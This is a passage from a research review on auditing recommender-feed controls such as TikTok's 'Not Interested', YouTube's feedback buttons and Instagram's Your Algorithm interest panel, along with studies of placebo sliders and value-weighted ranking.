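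To check the method, the researchers copied one cooking account four times. They requested the next 200 videos for the original, the four copies and three accounts with no history, using a request that doesn't report any viewing. The copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than the accounts with no history. The method reproduces what an account watched in its main feed, but not its searches.

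### Skipping and "Not Interested" on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues used copied accounts to test three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. They did five runs per topic, each with three phases of 200 videos. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo classified each video as on or off topic from its description, hashtags and similar text. Its labels matched the majority view of four human raters about 94% to 96% of the time. It missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the real cooking shares were probably somewhat higher than reported.

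In the first phase, an account searched for its topic and watched the first 25 results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its main feed, watching on-topic videos to the end and skipping the others within two seconds. Cooking made up 44.5% of this feed, compared with 8.5% for a baseline account that skipped everything. The increase was larger for the rarer topics, from 1.5% to 44.5% for sports betting and from 1.5% to 38% for fitness.

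The second phase tested ways of removing the topic from the feed. It began with a smaller follow-up test on cooking, which used two copied accounts and 400 videos in total for each behaviour. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that tapped "Not Interested", which was not statistically different from the baseline. The 30.5% is lower than the 44.5% in the first phase, perhaps because the copies lacked the 25 videos that the original account had found by searching.

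To decide whether such differences were real, the researchers used a standard test for comparing two shares:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of videos, and p is the share in both groups combined. A z above about 2.58 means that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. For the effect of skipping, 30.5% against 16%, z is about 4.9, well above that threshold. The test treats each video as an independent draw, which can overstate significance because a feed can serve similar videos in clusters. Repeating the experiment fifteen times helps compensate for this.

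The accounts that used the button watched each cooking video before tapping "Not Interested", so they sent two conflicting signals about it. The tap had more effect than the viewing. This is relevant to Trattner's question of whether a request or later behaviour takes priority, but it covers only a tap made immediately after the viewing.

In ten of the fifteen main runs, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. In the other five, skipping worked about as well.

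The third phase tested whether the change lasted. Some accounts kept skipping or tapping, while others started watching the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when an account that had resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic than the matching account that had not.

| Topic | Baseline share | Share after watching | Runs where the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
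|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after pressing the button. Small returns would not have counted, because with 200 videos per account, a topic at 5% of the feed had to reach about 12.5% to pass the test.

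A relapse may not always be a fault. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, and a feed that ignored this would be annoying. But someone who is trying to stop gambling and gives in to one betting video would want the earlier request to hold. The system receives the same signal in both cases. Betting came back least often, possibly because TikTok's rules limit gambling content, leaving less of it to show, but the experiment can't confirm that.

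The button is also hard to find because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold on the video. Many people may therefore never see the control that performed best in the experiment.

### YouTube's buttons, tested in two ways

Two older studies of YouTube reached very different conclusions about similar buttons. Both use data from 2021 and 2022, so they are now more useful for comparing methods than for describing YouTube.

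Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran a crowdsourced audit in which volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned participants to groups. The button did nothing for one group. For the others, it sent YouTube one of four existing signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. Of 22,722 participants, 6,147 rejected at least one video.

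Mozilla then looked at what YouTube recommended after each rejection. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and marked the recommendation as "bad" if it was too similar to the rejected video. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that the best signal, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of bad recommendations compared with the group whose button did nothing, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

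Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran 140 sock puppet accounts in August 2022, and 139 finished. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (active criticism of religion), the political left or the political right. The topic's share of the first ten homepage recommendations rose to between 20% and 37%, depending on the topic. Each account then tried one method of removing the topic, repeating it 40 times. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, reducing the topic's share by 88% on average.

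| Control | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 88% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 49% | 43% |
| "Dislike" | 45% on videos already watched, 30% on new recommendations | 12% |

Liu and colleagues' percentages are based on small counts. Each combination of topic and method covers five accounts with ten recommendations each, so one video changes the result by two percentage points. The direction is still clear for "Not interested", which reduced antitheist videos from 42% to 2% and left-wing ones from 28% to 10%.

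The results also suggest why blocking channels did worse than "Not interested" in the experiment. After an account blocked antitheist channels, 22% of its homepage was still antitheist videos from channels it had not blocked. After it used "Not interested", only 4% was antitheist. Blocking left the topic largely in place, while "Not interested" also reduced similar videos from channels the account had never acted on.

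In reply to Mozilla's findings, a YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the buttons "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because this could create echo chambers. Since YouTube didn't intend "Not interested" as a topic setting, the button's effect is a poor guide to how a real topic setting would perform.

Liu and colleagues found that the controls had no significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* also found that feedback made less difference there than on the homepage. Liu and colleagues think that the playing video largely determines what appears next to it, which would limit the effect of any earlier request.

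### Why scripted accounts and real people get different results

Part of the gap between 88% and 11% comes from how often the accounts used the buttons. The scripted accounts had up to 40 chances in a row to reject the same topic. Mozilla's participants rejected 30,314 videos in total, about five for each person who rejected any, possibly on different subjects. Few people would keep refreshing their homepage to reject every political video on it.

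Liu and colleagues' scripts did nothing except refresh and reject, whereas Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube after rejecting videos and may have watched similar ones. Mozilla acknowledges that this later viewing could justify some of the recommendations it counted as bad. But its interviews and surveys also found that people watched plenty of things they didn't want more of, such as "guilty pleasures", clickbait or a video they had opened by accident.

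Most people's accounts also have a longer history than scripted ones. A scripted account has watched a few dozen videos on one subject, so a burst of rejections changes a large part of the data the system has on that account. The same burst presumably makes less difference to someone with years of viewing on many subjects. Neither study tested this directly.

Finally, the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted every on-topic video on homepages they had deliberately filled with that topic. Mozilla measured how often a later recommendation resembled a particular rejected video, which was rare to begin with. In the group whose button did nothing, Mozilla estimated that this happened in about 2.3% of pairs of rejected videos and later recommendations. If the 11% reduction applied across the whole dataset, "Not interested" would lower the number from 23 to about 20 in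 every thousand pairs, a difference few people would notice. According to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*, 39.3% of the people in Mozilla's survey felt that the controls had no effect.

Sock-puppet audits are better at showing whether a control can work, because everything else stays the same, while audits with real people are better at showing whether it does work for the people who have it. Kaplan and colleagues note in their own study that real users like, share and follow, have several interests at once and are less persistent than a script. They add that a statistically significant change can still fall short of what users expect.

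### How quickly audit findings expire

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits, including one by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman (2022). They collected their data in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after that study. The work took about nine person-months. The published code for one audit was incomplete, and the link to another's code didn't work.

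Several findings had changed since the earlier audit, in which following an account was the strongest signal a user could send. In the new audit, watching a video was stronger. The earlier audit had found that watching more than about 75% of a video made little further difference, but in 2025 watching it four times had a strong effect. The average overlap between two accounts that behaved identically had fallen from 35% to 10%.

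Mosnar and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to TikTok changing its system, because the videos on the platform and the test method had also changed. They had corrected what they saw as mistakes in the earlier tests. In some of those tests, for example, accounts had watched videos on their chosen subject for less time than other videos.

The choice of measure also matters. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags on TikTok videos shown to American accounts that had all behaved the same way. The feeds were 25% to 38% similar on a strict measure and about 80% to 90% similar on a looser one that counted any shared hashtag or part of one. Depending on which figure they read, someone could conclude that TikTok shows everyone different things or much the same things.

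More worryingly, TikTok's records for the researchers' scripted accounts were missing most of the likes and follows, although the viewing history was almost complete. The researchers obtained the records under European data protection law, which lets people request the data a company holds about them. The same thing happened to ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. An audit that runs in a web browser may therefore test a button that has no effect on the recommender. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this risk by using the app.

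TikTok also bans scripted accounts, including five of Mosnar and colleagues' towards the end of their audit and fifteen more afterwards. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up.

Kaplan and colleagues' percentages describe TikTok at one point in time, and the company can change how much weight "Not Interested" carries at any time. This weakens any claim about what the button does today.

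### No audit yet of the new topic controls

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the topic controls that platforms have launched since late 2025, or of TikTok's slightly older Manage Topics sliders. Public information about their effects comes from company statements and from press coverage, which mostly describes the menus.

TikTok describes the effects of its controls cautiously. eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* (2025) quotes the company as saying that Manage Topics lets people "adjust how often they see content" in more than ten categories. TikTok was announcing a new slider for AI-generated videos. TechRepublic's *New TikTok Features Let Users Decide How Much AI Fills Their Feed* (2025) reports that the slider can reduce such videos but not remove them completely. Neither report gives a figure for how much less a person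 will see.

Instagram has also been open about being at an early stage. When Adam Mosseri presented new ways to reach Your Algorithm in June 2026, such as pulling down on the feed or swiping up from a reel, he said that "some might not work", according to Ammon News' *Instagram is testing more ways to customize 'Your Algorithm'* (2026). *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations* (Mangalam, 2026) describes the same shortcuts. Mosseri was talking about how people open the panel, and outsiders can't yet tell whether using it changes the feed.

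Part of the reason is timing, since the newest of these controls are only months old. But researchers have also studied other things. Mosnar and colleagues, citing a 2024 review of the field, noted that there were no audits of Instagram. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learns by trial and error which actions push a TikTok feed towards a chosen subject. It got twice as much negative mental health content as a control account. They tested only actions such as liking and skipping, and left the interests people set in their profiles to future work.

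### What an audit of a topic control would have to measure

The account-copying method would suit this audit well. Researchers could give one account a history of interest in cooking, copy it several times, set "less cooking" on some copies and leave the others alone. They would then need to answer four questions.

The audit should report the topic's share of the feed with and without the setting, alongside the effects of skipping and of "Not Interested". A test with 400 videos per group could easily miss a weak slider. If the slider lowered cooking's share from 30.5% to 25%, z would be only about 1.7, and researchers would need at least 900 videos per group to detect the change. The audit should also test requests for more of a topic, which the button studies did not cover. A "more cooking" setting could be compared with searching for and watching cooking videos, which raised the topic's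 share from 8.5% to 44.5%.

**How long do the effects last?** Each phase of Kaplan and colleagues' study lasted 200 videos, a few hours of viewing at most. Mozilla compared recommendations within a week of a rejection, within four weeks and later. Bad recommendations became rarer over time even for people whose button did nothing, perhaps because the estimate of their interests faded or because popular videos changed. An audit without a comparison group would wrongly credit the setting with this decline. Threads would be easy to test, because its requests are supposed to expire after a set number of days.

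A request for fewer cooking videos might also remove videos about nutrition, restaurants or farming. Some spillover is unavoidable, and people may want it, but it can do harm when one label covers very different things. Le and colleagues point out that some TikTok videos about eating disorders encourage purging, while others are about recovery. A setting that reduced both would also take away videos that might help.

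To test whether behaviour overrides the setting, the audit should set some copied accounts to "less cooking" and then watch every cooking video that still appears. If their feeds fill with cooking again, the setting is only one signal among many, and users can't rely on it to break a habit. The audit should check each part of the app separately, since the YouTube buttons had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

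Scripted accounts can answer all four questions for an artificial user. To find out what happens to real users, researchers would need to assign people at random to have the control or not. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a different setting in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, then measured their behaviour and political attitudes. Mozilla showed with its placebo button that outsiders can run a randomised test without the platform's help. But its extension worked in a web browser, and Kaplan and colleagues note that around two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices.

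## Do named controls show people how the system sees them?

A panel such as Instagram's Your Algorithm could be worth having even if its settings turn out to have little effect, because it lists what the system has inferred about a person. Trattner's reader, who looked up an illness for a friend, would at least see the illness on the list and could delete it. Without the list, the reader's only clue would be repeated recommendations about the illness.

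People who can see what the system has inferred about them can object to it and correct it. Outside researchers can also test what a control panel shows. If the panel for a scripted account lists "running", they can check whether the account ever watched running videos and whether its feed has more of them than other accounts' feeds.

In the 1990s the computer scientist Judy Kay, who worked on teaching software that models what each student knows, argued for "scrutable" user models, which people can inspect and correct. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to recommenders in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*. They call a description of a user scrutable if it is short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly. They propose that a system should write such a description and then recommend items from it alone.

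In the proposal, "alone" means that the description is all the information the system has about the person. Today's platforms add a description to a recommender that already has its own embeddings and behavioural signals, so the description can be wrong or incomplete without affecting the feed.

### What audits of earlier explanations found

Platforms have explained their choices to users for years, and researchers have checked the accuracy of some of those explanations. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) studied Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button on adverts. They ran their own advertising campaigns and compared the targeting options they had chosen with the explanations that recipients saw.

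The explanations were often incomplete. When the researchers had targeted several attributes, the explanation named at most one, so an advertiser could hide a sensitive attribute behind a common one. Some were also wrong. Quartz reported that an explanation could mention a location the researchers had not set. Facebook replied that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews adverts before publication.

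In 2023 Facebook added a "Your activity" section to the feature, listing things the user did that influenced the choice of advert. According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), this list comes from machine learning models similar to the ones that help deliver the adverts. Similar models will often produce matching results, but the explanation still comes from a different model from the one that made the decision.

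TikTok uses short messages to explain why it showed a user a particular video. Social Media Today quotes the company's list of reasons, which includes the user's own watching, liking, commenting and searching, the accounts they follow, and what is recent or popular in their region. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, checked these messages with sock-puppet accounts, some of which liked, shared or followed while others did nothing. They compared the messages with what each account had done and with information about the videos.

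The explanations always included some generic reasons, such as the video being popular in the user's country. Many of the personal reasons didn't fit the account. One account had never written a comment, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. The gaps that Mosnar and colleagues found in TikTok's records can't explain this error, because the account had no comments to record. A plausible cause is that TikTok generates the explanations separately from the recommendations, though an outside audit can't confirm this.

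A user could catch that error because it was about their own past, but nobody can check from their phone whether a video is popular in their country. A company that wants to avoid visible mistakes therefore has a reason to prefer vague explanations.

*Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured how common this vagueness is. It collected 210 examples of labels, messages and settings that explain platform decisions in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. By Guo and Wei's coding, 82% helped people understand something about the decision, but only 14% offered evidence to check, such as a history or a log, and 5% offered a way to contest the decision. Of the 114 examples about recommendations, eight (7%) offered evidence and two (2%) offered a way to contest the decision. Menus vary between accounts and regions, so the counts could differ for other users.

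An editable list of interests does better than most of these examples at letting users correct the system, since they can delete an entry. It does less well at showing the evidence for each interest, because the panel Instagram describes lists topics without the posts that led to them. Meta already has this information, since *CLEAR*, the system behind the panel, links each inferred interest to events in the user's history. If Instagram showed those events, a user could see, for example, that "reality TV" came from three clips a friend had sent. Some of the evidence would seem irrelevant, because a language model acting as judge rated only 77% of the links relevant.

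### How accurate are the interest lists?

Meta's figure of about 88.5% accuracy comes from 393 users, who rated 7,261 interests that the system displayed to them. In 41% of rejections, the user had viewed the content but had no personal interest in it. Another 29% were passing interests, like the friend's illness, and in 21% the user reported no interest. Most of the errors therefore came from correctly recording what someone watched but wrongly inferring that they cared about it.

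Google found a similar gap. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes interest labels for people on a video platform with billions of users. The researchers surveyed thousands of people in the United States, showing each person three videos from their recent history and the label a language model had written for those videos. More than 80% of respondents thought the label summarised the videos "very closely" or "extremely closely", but a smaller share, 71%, were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic.

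These surveys don't measure how many interests are missing, because people rated only labels that the system had produced. Wang and colleagues list missing interests among the main reasons for dissatisfaction, along with outdated interests, repetitive labels and interests inferred from occasional viewing. Meta's offline benchmark gives a rough estimate of how many are missing, because its users could also add interests that the system had missed. About 81% of the first ten interests from Meta's specialised model were right, but those ten covered only 29% of the interests in the users' corrected lists. These figures imply that users had about 28 interests each, so no list of ten could have covered much more than a third of them.

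Meta also made its lists more cautious by requiring at least three supporting events for each inferred interest. This raised the share of interests that matched a reference profile from 70% to 77%, but reduced the share of the reference profile that the lists included from 46% to 29%. The choice is reasonable for a public panel, where wrong guesses are embarrassing and may upset people. But while users can see the wrong guesses that remain, they have no way to notice the correct ones that the filter removed.

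### What an interest label can stand for

How much a person can learn from the word "running" in a panel depends on how the word relates to the ranking.

The description a person sees may be a summary that a language model wrote afterwards from their history or from a description of the posts in their feed. The summary can describe the history fluently and accurately without being the reason for any recommendation. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) uses the term fidelity for how accurately an explanation reflects the recommender's decision process, and notes that explanations can be plausible without it. *FIRE* (2025) makes the same criticism of systems that write explanations in the style of customer reviews. A reader can conclude from a summary that the account's history includes running videos, but not that deleting "running" would change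 the recommendations.

The label may instead be an input that the system uses to fetch or rank posts. Changing it then has an effect, but the reader still doesn't know how large that effect is compared with those of other inputs, or whether they can cancel it.

A label can also name something the ranker computes with, such as a sparse autoencoder feature. An auditor with access to the model could then work out how much a given setting changes each post's score. The name may still be wrong, as it was for the "tennis" feature that fired on a passage about divorce lawyers. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) goes further and replaces the user's embedding with a written profile, much as Radlinski and colleagues proposed. Its recommendations were about as good as those of popular recommenders. If someone deletes an interest from such a profile,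 the recommender has no other representation of them that retains it. The drawbacks include the slowness of language models and the fact that the profiles, which the system wrote from reviews, recorded almost only things people liked.

Instagram's panel mixes the first two, and its wording has changed. In December 2025, Instagram described the text at the top as a summary of the topics it "thinks you care about most", which is a guess about a person. By June 2026, the description was an AI-generated summary of the topics "influencing the posts and recommendations you see", which is a statement about causes.

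*CLEAR* provides good evidence for the second statement, at least for topics that users add themselves, by showing that these topics affect which videos the system recommends. Meta randomly assigned Instagram users to versions of the system with parts that act on added interests switched off, and measured the share of newly added interests that received a matching video the same day. With all three parts switched off, the share fell by 33.5 percentage points. Fetching extra candidates for the interest accounted for 13.7 points, reserving places near the top of the feed for 11.1, and raising the ranking scores for 8.7. The split depends on the order in which Meta switched the parts off.

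Someone who adds "running" and sees a running video that evening has learned very little about whether the setting works. In the same experiment, the average user with the full system received a matching video the same day for about 80% of the interests they had just added. Subtracting 33.5 points suggests that they would have received one for over 40% of those interests anyway, though Meta defined the two measures slightly differently.

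Removing a topic has a less certain effect. Meta stores a user's additions and removals separately from the system's inferences, and later inferences can't overwrite them. This answers part of Trattner's question about priority, because the user's request takes priority over later behaviour on the list. However, removed topics can still reappear in the feed. Meta tested an extra step that demoted posts similar to a removed interest, and it reduced same-day reappearances by 11.8% compared with the existing filter.

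Instagram presents the labels on individual posts, such as "From Running", as the reason for the recommendation. But Meta's system separately records how it found each post and which interest the post matches. A post can match "running" even if the system didn't use that interest to find it. If the label is based on the matching record, it describes the post's subject and may be wrong about why the post was recommended. The subject is usually right. In a sample of about 10,500 views of posts that the system had matched to interests people had added, a separate AI judge found 87% to be on topic.

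The panel doesn't show the ranking model's own embeddings or scores. *CLEAR* describes this as a deliberate choice "not to expose the recommender's entire internal state".

### What a short list leaves out

The main objection to interest lists is that a short, friendly list can make people think they have seen how the system works while stronger signals remain hidden. Meta's system card for Instagram recommendations lists signals such as how often a person opened the app in the past seven days, how many videos they played with the sound on, how long they spent on an author's posts over 84 days, and whether they use an iPhone or an Android phone. None of these is a topic, so people can't find or remove them in Your Algorithm.

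The topics don't account for all of a person's behaviour either. Meta could match only 54% of the events in users' histories to any interest it had retained, and the panel shows only some of the retained interests. On TikTok, an earlier audit that Mosnar and colleagues summarise found that only about 30% to 50% of videos were personalised from the user's interests and interactions. Even a perfect list of interests would not explain the rest or show whether men and women with the same list get different posts. Audits of a system's output can also miss such differences.

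In a live test at Google lasting more than 30 days, Wang and colleagues used the labels as an extra source of candidate videos, and watch time rose by 0.04%. That gain is worthwhile at Google's scale, but its small size suggests that the existing system already captured nearly all the information in the labels without using words.

Companies leave out some labels deliberately. The live system that Wang and colleagues describe uses a safety classifier to screen out labels that may be unsafe or sensitive, and Meta applies a policy filter. These filters protect people from seeing something painful in a menu, or having someone else see it on their phone. Quartz describes research in which people wanted explanations of adverts to be specific but found very exact ones creepy. However, the interests a company filters out are often the ones a person would most want to know about, and the rest of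 the recommender may still respond to the behaviour behind them.

Even an incomplete list can be checked. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) developed a way to check Google's Ad Settings page, which showed people the interests that Google had inferred about them. The researchers did not expect the page to be complete, so they looked for an extreme case they called opacity, in which some browsing significantly changes the adverts a person sees but changes nothing on the settings page. They found that visiting websites about substance abuse changed the adverts but not the settings page.

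Researchers could run the same test on Your Algorithm without access to Meta's code. They could create matching accounts, have half of them watch gambling videos, and then compare the two groups' feeds and panels. If the gambling accounts' feeds changed but their panels did not, the panels would be omitting something that affects recommendations.

The test has limits. If the panel showed "sports" while the feed filled with betting, researchers would have to argue about whether "sports" was a fair description. A list that passes the test for gambling could still fail it for depression, so the test can find omissions but can't prove there are none.

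Researchers should also compare a person's interest list with what the system recommended, rather than with everything the person read. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of records from a mobile news app with 1,583 user profiles. The categories that people said they preferred matched what they read better than chance, but covered only part of it. The app's logged recommendations for the day included 11.3% of the articles people clicked on, compared with 9.1% expected from a comparable pool of articles. Many clicks came through headlines, category tabs and other parts of the app. An auditor who compared the list with all of a person's reading would therefore blame the recommender for choices it had little to do with.

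## Do people use these controls, and are they better off for it?

People can't correct an interest list they never open, and only the companies know how many people open these lists. Meta appears to have published no usage figure in 2026 for Your Algorithm or its counterparts on Threads and Facebook, and TikTok appears to have published none for Manage Topics.

The other evidence of uptake is weak. In early 2026 Adam Mosseri described the first response to Your Algorithm as positive, according to VOI's *Meta Allows Users to Customize Their Own Algorithm on Instagram*, but a small group of enthusiasts could give that impression. At about the same time, Social Media Today wrote that it would be interesting to see how many people used Meta's controls. In June it wrote, "People won't use it, of course", but added that having the option seemed to quiet criticism anyway.

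Later that month, Instagram was testing shortcuts to the panel as part of an effort to make more people aware of it, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026). The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) notes that users were still asking for a chronological feed of the people they follow. Companies also promote features that are already popular, so the tests don't prove that few people had found the panel. But they are consistent with *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, in which the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which works on technology policy, judges feed controls in general to be limited and underused. The institute also sees signs that at least some people want more control.

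### Why settings go unused

People often don't know that a setting exists. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, asked 75 people about 35 Facebook settings, 11 of them invented. About half did no better than guessing. The researchers then asked 36 other people to find settings on Facebook, and each struggled to find at least one.

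When the same 36 people were shown the settings on a guided tour, 94% changed at least one. Sitting beside a researcher probably encouraged some of them, and Facebook's menus have changed since. Still, the difference between the search and the tour suggests that many settings go unused because people can't find them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute similarly recommends offering controls at moments such as signup.

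Even people who know about a control forget to use it. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested this with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. Fifteen people used it for ten days, and all could write preferences, such as seeing more scientific fun facts or avoiding video games. For one group, the extension also asked short questions during scrolling, suggested new preferences and kept adjusting the feed. The other group had to think of new preferences and remember to adjust the feed themselves.

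Over ten days, people who received prompts refined their preferences 11.50 times on average. The seven people who received none averaged 0.14 times, or one edit in total. They were also more likely to forget that the system existed or lose track of what they had asked for. The two groups rated the tool almost equally easy to use (84.1 and 83.2 out of 100), so the prompts don't seem to have been a burden.

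Fewer people make larger requests, which take more effort. Tools such as *Bonsai* (2025) let people describe a whole feed in plain language, but Barua and colleagues note that only a small fraction of users on platforms with custom feeds ever build one.

Distrust may also keep people from using these controls. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* warns that some users could see the feature as "a data grab". The suspicion is reasonable, because EMARKETER also thinks the feature could give marketers better information about what people want.

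### Settings that please people without working

Most of the experiments measure user satisfaction, which is a poor test of whether a control works. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018), which combined an experimental feed, an interview study and an online study, found that people were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not those controls did anything. One was a slider labelled "popularity" that shuffled the posts at random. It raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with having no setting.

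In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a larger scale. They randomly assigned 762 American adults to browse a Twitter feed for a minute with a working popularity slider, a fake one, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no setting.

The effect almost disappeared, with the largest difference between any two groups at about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. One reason is that only 32% of people with the working slider and 28% of those with the fake one touched their slider. Those who used either slider felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied. Having an unused slider on the screen made no detectable difference.

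Low use can't fully explain the small effect. In follow-up tests with 123 regular Twitter users, at least 60% used the sliders and the effect was still small. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports a similar result from 17 experiments with more than 10,000 people. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it actually made that outcome more likely.

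The placebo effect is therefore probably weaker than the 2018 result suggested. But in the larger experiment, people who used the working slider were not clearly more satisfied than people who used the fake one. A company therefore can't show that its control works as labeled just by reporting that users are happy.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Controls could help people most where their behaviour differs from their considered wishes. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement relies on revealed preferences, so it treats lingering on a furious political argument as a reason to show another.

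Barua and colleagues add the idea of reflective preferences, which people form by thinking about their goals and how they want to spend their time. Someone may not know what they want to see until a third video game clip in a row makes them realise they have had enough, so the extension asks its questions while people scroll.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the ranked feed on Twitter, now X, with a chronological one. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. They judged each tweet's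 tone and politics, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings in the chronological feed varied. A difference of 0.47 is nearly half that spread.

| Rating | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
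| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for named controls. Across all subjects, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking to the ones they would have seen in date order. In politics, however, they wanted the ranking's choices less than the date-ordered tweets. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. A setting for less political or less angry content would address a mismatch that a platform can't detect from behaviour alone.

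The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than the engagement feed.

Stated preferences have weaknesses too. People may tire after rating twenty tweets, or give answers that make them look good. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Scrolling past a tweet late at night also takes willpower that rating it in a survey does not.

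### Letting people set the weights of values

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people act on their stated preferences directly. Their controls name values instead of topics. They used 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, wealth and novelty. A language model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly each post on a person's X feed expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The person set a weight for each value between −1 and 1, and the system ranked the posts by

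score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where each v is a post's rating for one value and each w is the person's weight for it. Suppose someone sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5. A post rated 5 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 5 − 1 = 4. This is the "w × match" term from the earlier formula, added up over 19 concepts. The old score is missing. X's ranking had already chosen the pool of posts, but it affected their new order only by breaking ties.

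The first experiment tested whether people could recognise the result. Each of 141 participants saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that a questionnaire had shown to be important to them. They correctly picked the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The rate was 90% for feeds ranked by "caring" but only 47% for those ranked by "respect", meaning not upsetting others.

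In the second experiment, 250 people moved the sliders themselves, with each group allowed to adjust up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19. People who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one. Changing still more sliders made little further difference. Ratings of effort did not differ significantly between the groups, although some people with all 19 sliders complained of too many options and some with a limit complained of too few. People may therefore find a panel with many settings easy enough to use but have more trouble checking how it affects their feed.

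The 47 people with all 19 sliders tended to choose weights that moderately matched their personal values, with an average correlation of 0.39. A moderate match makes sense, because a person can value tradition without wanting to read about it. X's original feeds had strongly featured pleasure and novelty. The new feeds boosted values concerned with other people's welfare much more than achievement, power and wealth.

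Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found almost no correlation between the new order and X's order, and concluded that current ranking does not reflect the values people want to see. That conclusion goes a little too far, because a formula that ignores predicted engagement will usually produce a different order, whatever people want. More importantly, participants had to say which feed matched their settings, not which one they would rather read every day, and each took part in only one session.

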